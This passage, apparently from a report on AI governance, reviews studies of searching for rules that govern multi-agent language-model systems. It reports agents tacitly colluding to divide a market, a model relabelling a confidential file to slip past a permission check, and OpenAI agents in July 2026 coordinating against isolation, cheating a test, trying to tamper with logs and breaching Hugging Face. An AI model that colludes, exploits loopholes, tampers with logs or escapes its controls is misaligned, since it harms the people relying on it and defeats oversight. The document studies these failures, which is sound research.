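In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested a search in which a language model edits the written rules for six agents in a small game. They call these rules a constitution.

### The game and its score

The game takes place on a grid of 36 squares and lasts 40 turns. Three agents collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other three collect 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. On each turn it can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing what it carries, sending a message or resting. It can also try to steal, which works 40 per cent of the time, or attack another agent, which eliminates the victim a quarter of the time.

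The "Overseer" is an elimination rule, not an inspector or an AI overseer. Every ten turns, it removes the agent that has deposited the least. It doesn't examine what the agents did, correct anyone or spare a group that has worked well. Unless the agents kill one another first, it removes four of the six in every game. An agent can therefore improve its chances of survival by depositing more or by harming a rival.

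The search tried to maximise

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the average completed share of the two projects, and survival is the share of agents still alive at the end. Conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. A negative total counts as 0. Because at most two of the six agents can survive, no rules can score more than

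0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/6 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.6

### How the search ran

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both played the agents and edited the rules. The search started from hostile rules that told agents to sabotage the other team and hoard resources. For each new version, the editor received a set of rules with their score, productivity and conflict rate, and rewrote the rules. The agents then played two games under the new version.

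The search developed three populations of up to ten rule sets in parallel for 30 rounds. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each population moved to the next population. The search usually edited high-scoring rule sets, but 10 per cent of the time it picked one at random. It also kept good rule sets of different lengths so that one style could not displace the rest.

The researchers compared the winning rules with three other sets, each over ten games. One was the hostile set, another consisted of three general principles (be helpful, be harmless and be honest), and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third in a single attempt.

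| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Three general principles | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The winning set has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. If you carry something your team needs, deposit it at once.
2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
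3. If you carry nothing your team needs and are standing on something it does need, gather it.
4. Move towards the resource your team is shortest of.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Send a message to everyone only if you find a square with two or more needed units.
7. Don't attack or steal unless another agent attacks you that turn.

These rules tell an agent what to do on almost every turn. Under the general principles, agents spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts and only 25 per cent on productive work. One agent carrying wood reasoned that honesty required it to share information, so it announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it. Under the winning rules, productive work rose to 84 per cent of actions, and messages and gifts fell to 0.9 per cent. With fewer messages, people had less to read about what the agents intended.

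The score improved in a few large steps. Removing aggression in the first round raised it from 0 to 0.104, and it reached 0.254 by round 11. It rose to 0.517 in round 18 with the rule about moving towards the scarcest resource, and to 0.577 in round 23 with "deposit first". The final rules averaged slightly less, 0.556, over ten games. Kumar and colleagues didn't remove the rules one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

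### Where the gain came from

The score covers three goals, but the whole improvement from 0.249 to 0.556 came from productivity. Survival adds the same 0.1 for every set of rules except the hostile one, and general principles such as "be harmless" had already eliminated conflict. The search raised the score by finding better instructions for collecting wood and stone.

The general principles are also a weak baseline. They don't cover when to deposit or how to avoid elimination, and a person who had watched one game would probably have told the agents to deposit what they were carrying. Kumar and colleagues report that the search beat the human-designed rules by 123 per cent, but they didn't test rules written by a person who knew the game and could revise them after each trial. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a search finds better rules than a manager who tries hard.

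The comparison with Claude has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the instructions they print describe the game without giving the score. Claude also had only one attempt and never saw a game, while the search tested dozens of versions. The search's editor also got hints from its instructions, which included questions about whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns. The fairest conclusion is that feedback from trials helps a great deal, which is the main reason to run a search.

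Other sensible-sounding rules did badly in trials. Under "altruistic helper" rules, agents kept handing resources to each other instead of depositing them, and the score was 0.22. "Aggressive defender" rules led to all-out conflict and a score of 0.05.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether three populations work better than one. Three searches with a single population reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255. The last got stuck on rules under which agents sent messages almost constantly. Two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. The researchers credit the variety of rules, but three populations also test three times as many versions in each round. The search that reached 0.530 is more informative because it stopped after 11 rounds, when it had tested about 33 versions, close to the 30 in a full search with one population. It beat two of the three single-population searches, which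 fits the researchers' explanation, but five searches are too few to settle it.

The productivity figures don't fit the published description of the game. Six agents act for ten turns each, then five agents do, then four, then three, which makes 180 turns. The description states that an agent gathers one unit per turn, so the group can collect at most 180 of the 300 units it needs, or 60 per cent, but the reported figure is 91 per cent. The simulation must have worked differently, perhaps by letting agents gather more at once. The ranking of the rules may still be right, but the exact scores need an independent check.

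### The same rules in a longer game

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, compared rules found by search with rules the agents wrote themselves and with no rules. Every ten turns, each self-governing agent could propose up to two rule changes, and a majority vote decided which ones passed. Each condition had ten games, again with six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B.

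On the grid, the rules from the search scored 0.458, compared with 0.319 for the agents' own rules. The winning set has the same seven rule names as before and nearly the same wording. The result is good evidence that those rules work repeatedly, but weak evidence that a new search would find them again.

The scores also show a flaw in the objective. The new game lasted 80 turns with an elimination every ten, which is enough to remove all six agents by turn 60. Niranjani and colleagues write that two agents survive, but the reported scores match only if none do. With productivity of 0.916 and no conflict, the score is

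0.5 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.458

A group with no survivors therefore scored three-quarters of the 0.6 that the researchers treat as the maximum. As in the earlier example of a penalty for harm, enough useful work made up for a bad outcome.

### When the payoffs change

The follow-up also used a public goods game, much like the common-fund game in "Democratic AI", except that the pool is always split equally. Each of the six agents receives 10 tokens a round, and whatever they contribute to the pool grows by half. If all six contribute everything, each ends the round with 15 tokens. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, it ends with 22.5 and the others with 12.5 each.

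The search found three rules for this game: contribute all 10 tokens, announce that you will, and punish an agent that contributed less by spending one token to remove three of its tokens. The researchers then kept these rules but changed how much the pool grew.

| Each token in the pool becomes | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tokens | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
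| 1 token | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 tokens | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When each contributed token shrinks to 0.75, an agent that contributes 10 gets back 7.5 even if everyone else contributes too. The group would do better if nobody contributed, but the rules still require agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who stops, so the rules go from the best of the three options to the worst.

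The agents earn only about half as many tokens as before, but the score hardly changes because it compares their wealth with what they would have earned by contributing fully. A company that watched only this score would see nothing wrong unless it also tried the alternatives.

The agents that wrote their own rules could see how much the pool grew, and their rules did better than no rules in all three versions. None of these agents proposed spending tokens to punish others. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing agents are reluctant to punish their own members. That may be true, but one of the agents' rules listed in the paper imposes a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. The agents also had only four rounds of voting, without debate, while the search had 30 rounds of feedback. The researchers did not test the search's rules without the punishment, so punishment may not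 explain the higher scores.

In a third game, agents traded goods without knowing what the others needed. All three conditions scored between 0.419 and 0.438, with no clear difference. A good offer depends on what the other trader has and wants, which a general rule can't specify.

All these results come from groups of six. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) later tested the grid rules against evolving opponents, but again with six agents. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates 100 workers while a language model searches for better tax rates in seven income brackets. The population is larger, but the task is much simpler, because each worker only chooses how many hours to work a week. Rules that work for six agents on a grid, or for 100 separate workers, could still fail for 1,000 coding agents that share one database.

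### Limits first, then the score

In the grid game, conflict merely lowers the score. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, instead reject any option that breaks a hard limit, then choose the best of the rest. They call this method Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance.

The system chooses messages that encourage 80 simulated agents to cooperate. Every ten steps, a language model drafts an influence campaign, and the system adds variants, some of them deliberately manipulative, for a total of six candidates. The limits rule out candidates that appeal to fear, make exaggerated or misleading claims, or have an intensity above 0.8. The system ranks the rest by how much cooperation they should produce, minus penalties for manipulation and pressure. It also weakens the chosen campaign by 30 per cent and makes its effect fade faster.

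| Method | Cooperation | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.888 |
| Limits, then the most intense campaign left | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| Full method | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.982 |

Compared with the unrestricted system, the full method scored about 0.10 lower on cooperation and about 0.12 higher on autonomy. Cooperation started at roughly 0.65 in all three cases, so the full method kept a little over half of the unrestricted system's increase. The unrestricted system chose a fear-based campaign all ten times.

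The hard limits alone account for about four-fifths of the gain in autonomy. The remaining steps raised autonomy by 0.025 and lowered cooperation by another 0.032. They made little difference to a combined score that multiplies cooperation, autonomy, fairness and honesty of information (0.741 against 0.733), and over five repeats that difference could easily have been chance.

These figures say less about autonomy than they seem to. The 80 agents aren't language models. They follow a formula in which more exposure to the campaigns makes cooperation more likely, and the researchers calculate autonomy from the same exposure:

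autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × average of (exposure × susceptibility)

The full method reduces exposure directly, so autonomy has to rise. Nobody observed an agent making a freer choice.

The order of the steps is still useful for a company's search. Cooperation was almost the same when far fewer candidates were manipulative (0.766 instead of 0.770), so manipulative candidates did little harm once the filter was in place. But filtering was easy because each candidate specified its own theme, type of claim and intensity. A filter could check a configuration's permissions just as easily, but not how many inspector hours it will need.

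### Seven forms of government

A governing configuration also determines who proposes, reviews and carries out work. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) used their SocialSystemArena framework to compare seven such arrangements, each modelled on a historical government. They designed the arrangements by hand rather than finding them by search, but the comparison shows how much a search could gain by changing the structure.

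Three of the forms, based on Qin-Han China, the Soviet Union and the Mongol Empire, are chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. In the form based on Tang China, a reviewer can send a plan back for revision before six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. The US federal form has five reviewers, and a rejection ends the task. In the form based on Edo Japan, a coordinator divides the work among four independent agents. The Athenian form puts proposals to seven voters.

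Fei and colleagues tested each form with three language models on 23 short office tasks, such as drafting emails, and on 104 longer tasks with many steps.

| Model | Best and worst form on short tasks | Best and worst form on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Tang 88.2%, US federal 43.0% | Qin-Han 49.8%, US federal 37.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Mongol 67.3%, Soviet 8.7% | Soviet 55.5%, Edo 47.8% |
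| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Edo 87.7%, Tang 27.2% | Qin-Han 25.4%, US federal 15.7% |

No form is best for every model and task length. The Tang form is the best for MiniMax on short tasks and the worst for Gemini. The Soviet form is Kimi's worst on short tasks and its best on long ones. Fei and colleagues report gaps of more than 57 points between the best and worst arrangements for every model on the short tasks, but MiniMax's worst arrangement is a single agent, which scored 31.1 per cent. Among the seven forms alone, MiniMax's gap is 45 points. With Gemini, a single agent scored 63.8 per cent on the short tasks and beat five of the seven forms.

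The Tang form's failure with Kimi shows how a check can backfire. The reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks hit the 32-step limit without approval. With MiniMax, the same reviewer soon approved the plans, and no task scored zero. Repeated rejection doesn't explain the poor result with Gemini, where tasks took only 5.6 steps on average but 15 still scored zero.

Each combination had only one run, so some of the differences are luck. If eight equally good arrangements each had an even chance of passing every task, the best would typically beat the worst by about 30 points on 23 tasks and 14 points on 104. Real results should vary less, because some tasks are easy or hard for every arrangement. The gaps of 45 to 61 points on the short tasks are therefore too large to be luck alone, but the gaps of 8 to 12 points on the long tasks might be. The forms also differ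 in their number of agents and in the personality their instructions give each role, so structure may not be the only cause.

### Can a company reuse a configuration?

If a company found the Tang form while using MiniMax and then switched to Gemini, its success rate on the short tasks would fall from 88 to 27 per cent. Gemini could have reached 88 per cent with the Edo form. The public goods rules also failed when the payoffs changed, even though the agents and the model stayed the same. A search finds a configuration for a particular model, set of tasks and set of payoffs, so the company should test it again when any of these changes. The test should include simpler alternatives, such as no rules or a single agent, because the company may not be able to tell from the old configuration's score alone that it has become the wrong choice.

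Retesting a configuration takes far less work than repeating the search. Kumar and colleagues used ten games to test their final rules and about 180 to find them. They put the cost of a search at $50 to $100. The 180 games had 180 turns each, or about 32,000 agent decisions in total, so each decision cost 0.15 to 0.3 cents. The company's 1,000 coding agents make about 7.5 million decisions a week. At the same price, a one-week trial would cost roughly $12,000 to $23,000, and a search of 180 trials would cost $2 million to $4 million. Coding agents would probably cost more per decision. The company could save money by testing with 50 agents, but it might miss problems that arise only with 1,000, such as an overloaded database.

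Another option is to search again for every task, as *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, starting from a pool of configurations that worked on earlier tasks. Each configuration specifies the agents' instructions, tools and language models, and which agents pass work to which. A language model changes one of these at a time or combines two configurations, using records of what went wrong. An AI judge scores the results, with a deduction for cost and delay, so the search doesn't need the right answers. On a set of hard reasoning questions, EvoMAS scored 58.7 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for an earlier evolutionary method.

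Hu and colleagues didn't consider agents with conflicting goals, and their score has no term for harm. Running a new search for every task could also leave the inspectors with 50,000 configurations to read each week, one for each change, instead of a page of rules.

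## Do the rules hold when agents adapt to them and to each other?

A search for good rules usually tests candidates on agents that have only just read them. Once the rules are in force, agents can learn which violations go unnoticed, copy what works for others and respond to one another's behaviour. Rules that scored well in the trials may stop working, even if each agent still looks fine when an inspector examines it individually.

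### How every agent can pass while the population does harm

Suppose a second agent has to approve each change to the company's code. Two agents that often review each other's work may learn that a quick approval earns a quick approval in return. Every change still has the required approval, so an inspector may find nothing wrong unless they compare the two agents. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms help each other like this at their customers' expense without agreeing to.

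*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion through repeated contact, and that audits of single agents can't detect this. The overloaded database was a similar failure, since each agent kept to its own allowance. The same problem can arise when agents share information. One agent may give a supplier a customer's postcode and another may give the same supplier the customer's date of birth, which together might identify the customer even though neither does alone.

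Mistakes can also spread through agents that follow every rule. Suppose one agent records a price in the wrong currency, and each agent with the wrong figure passes it to two new agents every hour. After six hours, 729 agents have the wrong figure, and all but the first copied it correctly.

### Two firms that can gain by dividing a market

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules with penalties could prevent tacit collusion. Two language-model agents each ran a firm and tried to earn as much as possible. Every round, each agent decided how much of two products to make. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they saw recent quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes from one round to the next.

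The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues. In that market, one firm could make the first of two products for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and its rival had the opposite costs. Each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold.

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, customers get fewer units, both prices rise to $70, and each firm earns $1,800.

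Either firm could then earn an extra $200 in one round by also making 20 units of its rival's product. But the rival would probably do the same, and both would soon earn less. An agent can therefore end up dividing the market just by seeking the highest profit, and its production plan looks like an ordinary business decision.

### What a governance graph contains

A governance graph maps the legal states an agent can be in, with arrows for the permitted moves between them. The graph in this experiment has five states.

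| State | What it means for the firm | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | No penalty | Evidence of collusion leads to a warning |
| Warning | A public notice, but no cost | The warning expires, or continued collusion leads to a fine |
| Fined | Loses 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Better behaviour leads back to Active, directly or through Credited, and persistent collusion can lead to suspension |
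| Credited | Has used a credit, earned through good behaviour, to reduce its penalty | Returns to Active |
| Suspended | Can't produce anything for a fixed period | The suspension expires |

A public file called the manifest contains this graph, the size of the fines, the conditions for recovery and the rules that link evidence to each move. The system publishes it before the agents make their first decision, and nobody can change it during the run.

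One program, the Oracle, looks for collusion in the public market data. It checks whether firms change their output in the same direction at the same time, whether their quantities stay nearly identical for several rounds, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm concentrates on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, imposes penalties. It can make only the moves the manifest allows, and it records each one in a log that nobody can edit.

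The fines work the same way as audit penalties. In the example, collusion earns each firm an extra $356 a round. The lowest fine takes 35 per cent of $1,800, or $630, so collusion stops paying once the chance of a fine is a little over 56 per cent. With a fine of 100 per cent, a chance of about 20 per cent is enough.

### What the market experiment found

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions: no rules, a written prohibition in the agents' instructions, and the governance graph. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six set-ups, three with the same model running both firms and three with a different model running each firm. They ran each set-up 15 times per condition, for 90 runs per condition.

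They rated collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' market shares and specialisation with those of competing firms. The complete division in the example would count as severe.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
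| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The governance graph lowered the average rating in all six set-ups. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Under it, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

The threat of a fine rarely prevented collusion from the start. The system took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs with the governance graph, and it issued 427 fines in all. The first sanction in those runs took effect in about round five on average. A company that uses such a system should therefore expect some violations before the agents change their behaviour.

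Besides imposing penalties, the graph sent the agents a notice every round with their status and advice to make both products. The main comparison has no group that received the notices without the fines, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

A more serious problem is that the Oracle monitors the same market shares and specialisation that the researchers use to rate collusion. Suppose both firms in the example cut their output of each product by 18 per cent. Their shares and specialisation stay the same as under competition, so the rating would be 0. But the price rises to $70, as it did when they divided the market, and each firm earns about $1,580 instead of $1,444. The Oracle might detect a sudden cut by both firms, but probably not a series of small ones. The main results don't include prices, so they don't show whether customers were better off.

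The researchers chose the penalties by screening a few candidate systems, testing the best on a second family of models, and fixing the winner before the final runs. This makes it less likely that the winner was just lucky, but all the tests were in a market with two firms. Collusion could look different with three firms, or with agents that can send each other messages.

### When a written rule was enough

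Written rules did much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent needed a specialist to work on a confidential file. Sending the file to an outside specialist was worth 10 points but broke the rules unless the agent first got approval, which reduced the value to 9. The alternative within the organisation was worth between 2 and 10 points. Four families of models completed 384 runs under each kind of rule.

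| Rule | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Software that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

Under the detailed rule, converting or relabelling a file doesn't lift its restrictions. The first software check didn't account for this. In all 22 failures, the agent altered the file in a way that made its current permission less strict, and the software let it through. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 found that the rules blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it out, although its instructions hadn't mentioned loopholes. That model was responsible for 18 of the 22 violations.

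The detailed rule and the second software check had the same number of violations, but agents given the detailed rule never tried to break it. Under the software check, agents attempted a violation in 51 runs. The software stopped them every time, and in 44 of those runs the agent then finished the task safely. The detailed rule was less dependable, because agents committed seven violations when the researchers added the file's original permission to it.

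The written rule may have worked better here because the prohibited act was a single, recognisable step. In the market, an agent had to realise that its profitable production plan amounted to collusion. The agent here also gave up little by following the rule, since it could get approval and lose only one point. Only one agent made decisions in this experiment, so it can't show how written rules work when several agents adapt to one another.

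### Rules that evolve against an opponent

In the market, the rules stayed the same while the agents adapted. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the rules of two opposing groups. Three "Blue" agents started with rules to contribute generously to a common pool and punish free-riders, who take their share without contributing. Three "Red" agents started with rules to contribute little and mislead the others. The pool worked as in Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game. In each of 30 generations, the model revised Blue's rules against Red's latest ones, then Red's against Blue's latest.

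Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. This could look like a stalemate between attackers and defenders, but the formula suggests otherwise:

score = 0.5 × use of the pool + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × free-riding within the group

No agent can die in this game, so survival is always 1 and the highest possible score is 0.8. To score 0.782, Red needed at least 96 per cent on use of the pool. The search had largely turned the free-riders into cooperators. Kumar and colleagues say Red learned to contribute because of Blue's punishments, but Red's own score also rewarded contributions.

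The result was very different when Red's only objective was to lower Blue's score, with Blue averaging about 0.20. The set-up was otherwise the same, so Blue presumably kept revising its rules, but its score never recovered. Nine of the 30 generations don't count because the language model produced faulty edits.

The researchers also returned to the grid game and gave Blue the seven rules from their earlier search. At first, each group's score depended only on its own results, and Red learned to collect resources instead of attacking. They then changed the search's objective to Red's score minus Blue's. Red still didn't overtake Blue in any of the 30 generations.

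The search's failure to beat the seven rules is weak evidence that they are safe. The researchers also wrote a 20-line program that walked towards the nearest opponent and attacked. It eliminated every Blue agent by turn eight, and the search never found an attack nearly as effective.

Red's attacks weakened over time partly because of luck in the search. When Red's only objective on the grid was to harm Blue, and the search tested each version in two games, the attack score peaked at 0.87 and ended at 0.51, where 1 means that Blue scores nothing. With five games per version, it ended at 0.83. The two-game search had presumably kept some weak attacks that did well by chance.

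Changing what agents could do also helped the defenders. The researchers lowered the success rate of a lone attack from 25 to 5 per cent and raised the rate for attacks with a nearby ally to 60 per cent. Red's average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66 because it struggled to coordinate. A company could require two agents to act together before anything irreversible happens, though this would fail if the agents were good at coordinating. Each of these results comes from a single run of the search, so another run might produce different results.

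### Agents that vote on their own laws

Another option is to let agents change their own rules as conditions change. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents managed a fishery for up to 12 rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed seven fish a round and had to drop out if its catch and savings couldn't cover this.

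The agents could write laws as short programs, for example to limit catches, share out savings or exile a member. Software tested each law and showed the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved the law, it applied in every later round.

In the most productive lake, the agents could catch 50 fish a round without reducing the stock, and they needed only 35. The second lake shrank over time and had just enough fish for all five agents if they saved some early on. In the third, the sustainable catch fell to 28, enough for only four. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, with five runs for each of eight models, and counted how many communities lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

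| Lake | Survival without laws | Survival with the agents' own laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, survival rose by 22.5 percentage points, or nine more communities out of 40. This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211), so it may be due to chance. Survival did not rise significantly in either of the other lakes.

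The agents did propose exile, which counts as survival in these figures as long as nobody starves. Laws whose preview named the agent to be exiled made up 17 per cent of all proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed. Rehm concludes that voting was the main obstacle, but some of the rejections may have been sensible. In the third lake, which could support four agents, 91 of 118 such proposals would have removed at least two agents at once.

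Letting one agent pass laws without a vote didn't solve the problem, as only 15 per cent of communities in the third lake survived. When communities started with 100 fish in a shared reserve, 27.5 per cent survived, mostly by sharing out the reserve and keeping all five members. Giving agents more time to reason also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, but these communities survived by passing laws that exiled members.

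Rehm then tested one exile law with different previews. The law won 8.3 per cent of votes when the preview named the victim, and 54.7 per cent when the exile was delayed to a later round, so the preview showed nobody leaving. The gap remained when the voters could read the full program, and most of them mentioned the exile in their reasons. Agents' votes therefore depend heavily on how someone presents the choice.

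A search will also miss a harmful part of a rule if that part takes effect only after the trial ends. For example, a rule that relaxes the security test after 60 days would look harmless in a 30-day trial.

### What the agents organised at OpenAI in July 2026

The largest known case of agents organising themselves was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was not an experiment on rules. About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated during a test of their cybersecurity skills, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

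According to Törnberg, the agents shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed common conventions, which let them achieve things that isolated agents probably couldn't have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. The test score was meant to measure individual skill, but the agents had come to pursue it as a group.

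OpenAI's agents gained by pooling their work, as the labs in the "society of researchers" do, but no person was in charge of the budget or the direction. Collusion in the market was different because each firm gained if the other held back.

The five inspectors in the invented company would need 583 hours to read such a conversation, or almost three weeks of work for all five, if each of the 70,000 messages and files took 30 seconds. Counting the messages would have been more useful, because isolated agents shouldn't be exchanging any. But someone has to know where to look and then act on the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: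 Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

A comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) quotes an agent that recognised another agent's actions as malicious and decided not to take part, but its refusal did not stop the attack.

The incident shows that agents can organise themselves against their operator's restrictions, but not how often they would do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's own assessment is that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

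The outside investigation was also limited. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes most of the two months in which the behaviour developed, a period that might have shown how the cooperation began.

### Attacking the rules during the search

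One response to these problems is to attack the rules before using them. After the editor proposes a set of rules, other agents try to profit by breaking or avoiding them. The editor sees which attempts worked and revises the rules. The search keeps a version only if it withstands the attacks.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose testing governance graphs in this way as future work. Attackers might look for behaviour just below a threshold or for cycles of behaviour that incur no penalty. In the market, for example, a firm could collude until it received a warning, behave until the warning expired, and start again. If it stopped early enough each time, it would never pay a fine.

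*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for agents with different owners. A language model explains why an attack succeeded, and the explanation guides the next version of the rules. This paper also leaves the actual attacks, the revised rules and the before-and-after measurements to later work.

The AI Economist provides some support for letting agents adapt during a search, since its planner kept improving taxes while the agents learned to avoid them. But those agents were small neural networks trained to increase their own income, not attackers looking for every weakness in the rules.

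Kumar and colleagues come closest to testing the idea with language models, and their results are not encouraging. In the grid game, Blue's final score was 0.566 when it kept its seven rules and only Red revised its own, and 0.191 when both groups revised theirs. This doesn't prove that revision made Blue's rules worse, because Blue faced different opponents in the two runs and the search also rewarded it for lowering Red's score. The researchers don't claim that rules evolved under attack are more robust, since they didn't test them against new attackers.

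None of these papers compares rules found by a search that included attackers with rules found by an equally long search that didn't. A fair comparison would test both sets of rules against new attackers and also measure how much useful work honest agents can do under each. If attacks succeeded in half of the games under the rules found without attackers and in a quarter under the rules found with them, about 55 games with each set would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

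The search itself would be much more expensive. The original search for the seven rules took about 180 games, or two for each version. Testing every version in five games against each of five attackers would take 2,250 games, 12.5 times as many. A company whose ordinary search would cost $2 million to $4 million would instead spend $25 million to $50 million. It could reduce that cost by attacking only the most promising versions.

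Even then, the tests would cover only the attacks that the attackers thought of. The company should include simple attacks written by people, since a 20-line program did better than 30 generations of search. It should also include attackers that run on different models from the editor. Some trials should be long and involve many agents that can communicate, because six agents in a 40-turn game are unlikely to show what 1,200 could organise in a week.

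## Can a few people check what the search has found?

A search may test dozens of rule sets over thousands of decisions, but the inspectors have to approve only one. The seven rules for the grid game fit on half a page, and Kumar and colleagues argue that people can read, audit and change such rules. The five inspectors have about 14 seconds to check each change their agents make in a week, but they could spend a whole week, 200 hours between them, on half a page of rules.

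Rules that are easy to read are an advantage, but they can still serve an incomplete objective, score well by luck, hide the agents' work from inspectors or fail outside the tests.

### What the objective leaves out

Suppose the managers value both working changes and documentation, the written explanations that help people maintain the code, but the objective counts only working changes. The agents have 100 hours of computing to divide between the two. Spending h hours on either one produces work worth 10 × √h to the company, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

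| Hours on changes | Hours on documentation | Score on the objective | Real value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 134 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 134 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the agents start at 20 hours on changes, the search first helps the company. After 50 hours the search harms it, but the score keeps rising, so managers who watch only the score have no reason to stop the search.

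*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people always prefer more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine receives an objective that covers only some of these attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

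That may be harmless if the lowest value isn't very bad. The stronger result requires that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the real value below any level people name, whichever attributes they included and however the machine optimises. In the table, the loss stops at a value of 100 because documentation can't fall below zero. Security or customers' trust could fall much further.

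Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the turning point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose total value depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the system optimised only the first two, the total value rose, levelled off and then fell. Optimising any other pair also eventually led to a loss.

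An inspector would probably notice a rule that told agents to write no documentation, but might miss a sensible-sounding rule such as "Submit a change as soon as its tests pass", which could also lead agents to skip documentation.

### Can people write a safer objective?

People can't list everything they value, so they can't fix the problem just by adding whatever is missing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, who also have to put their intentions into terms that others can apply.

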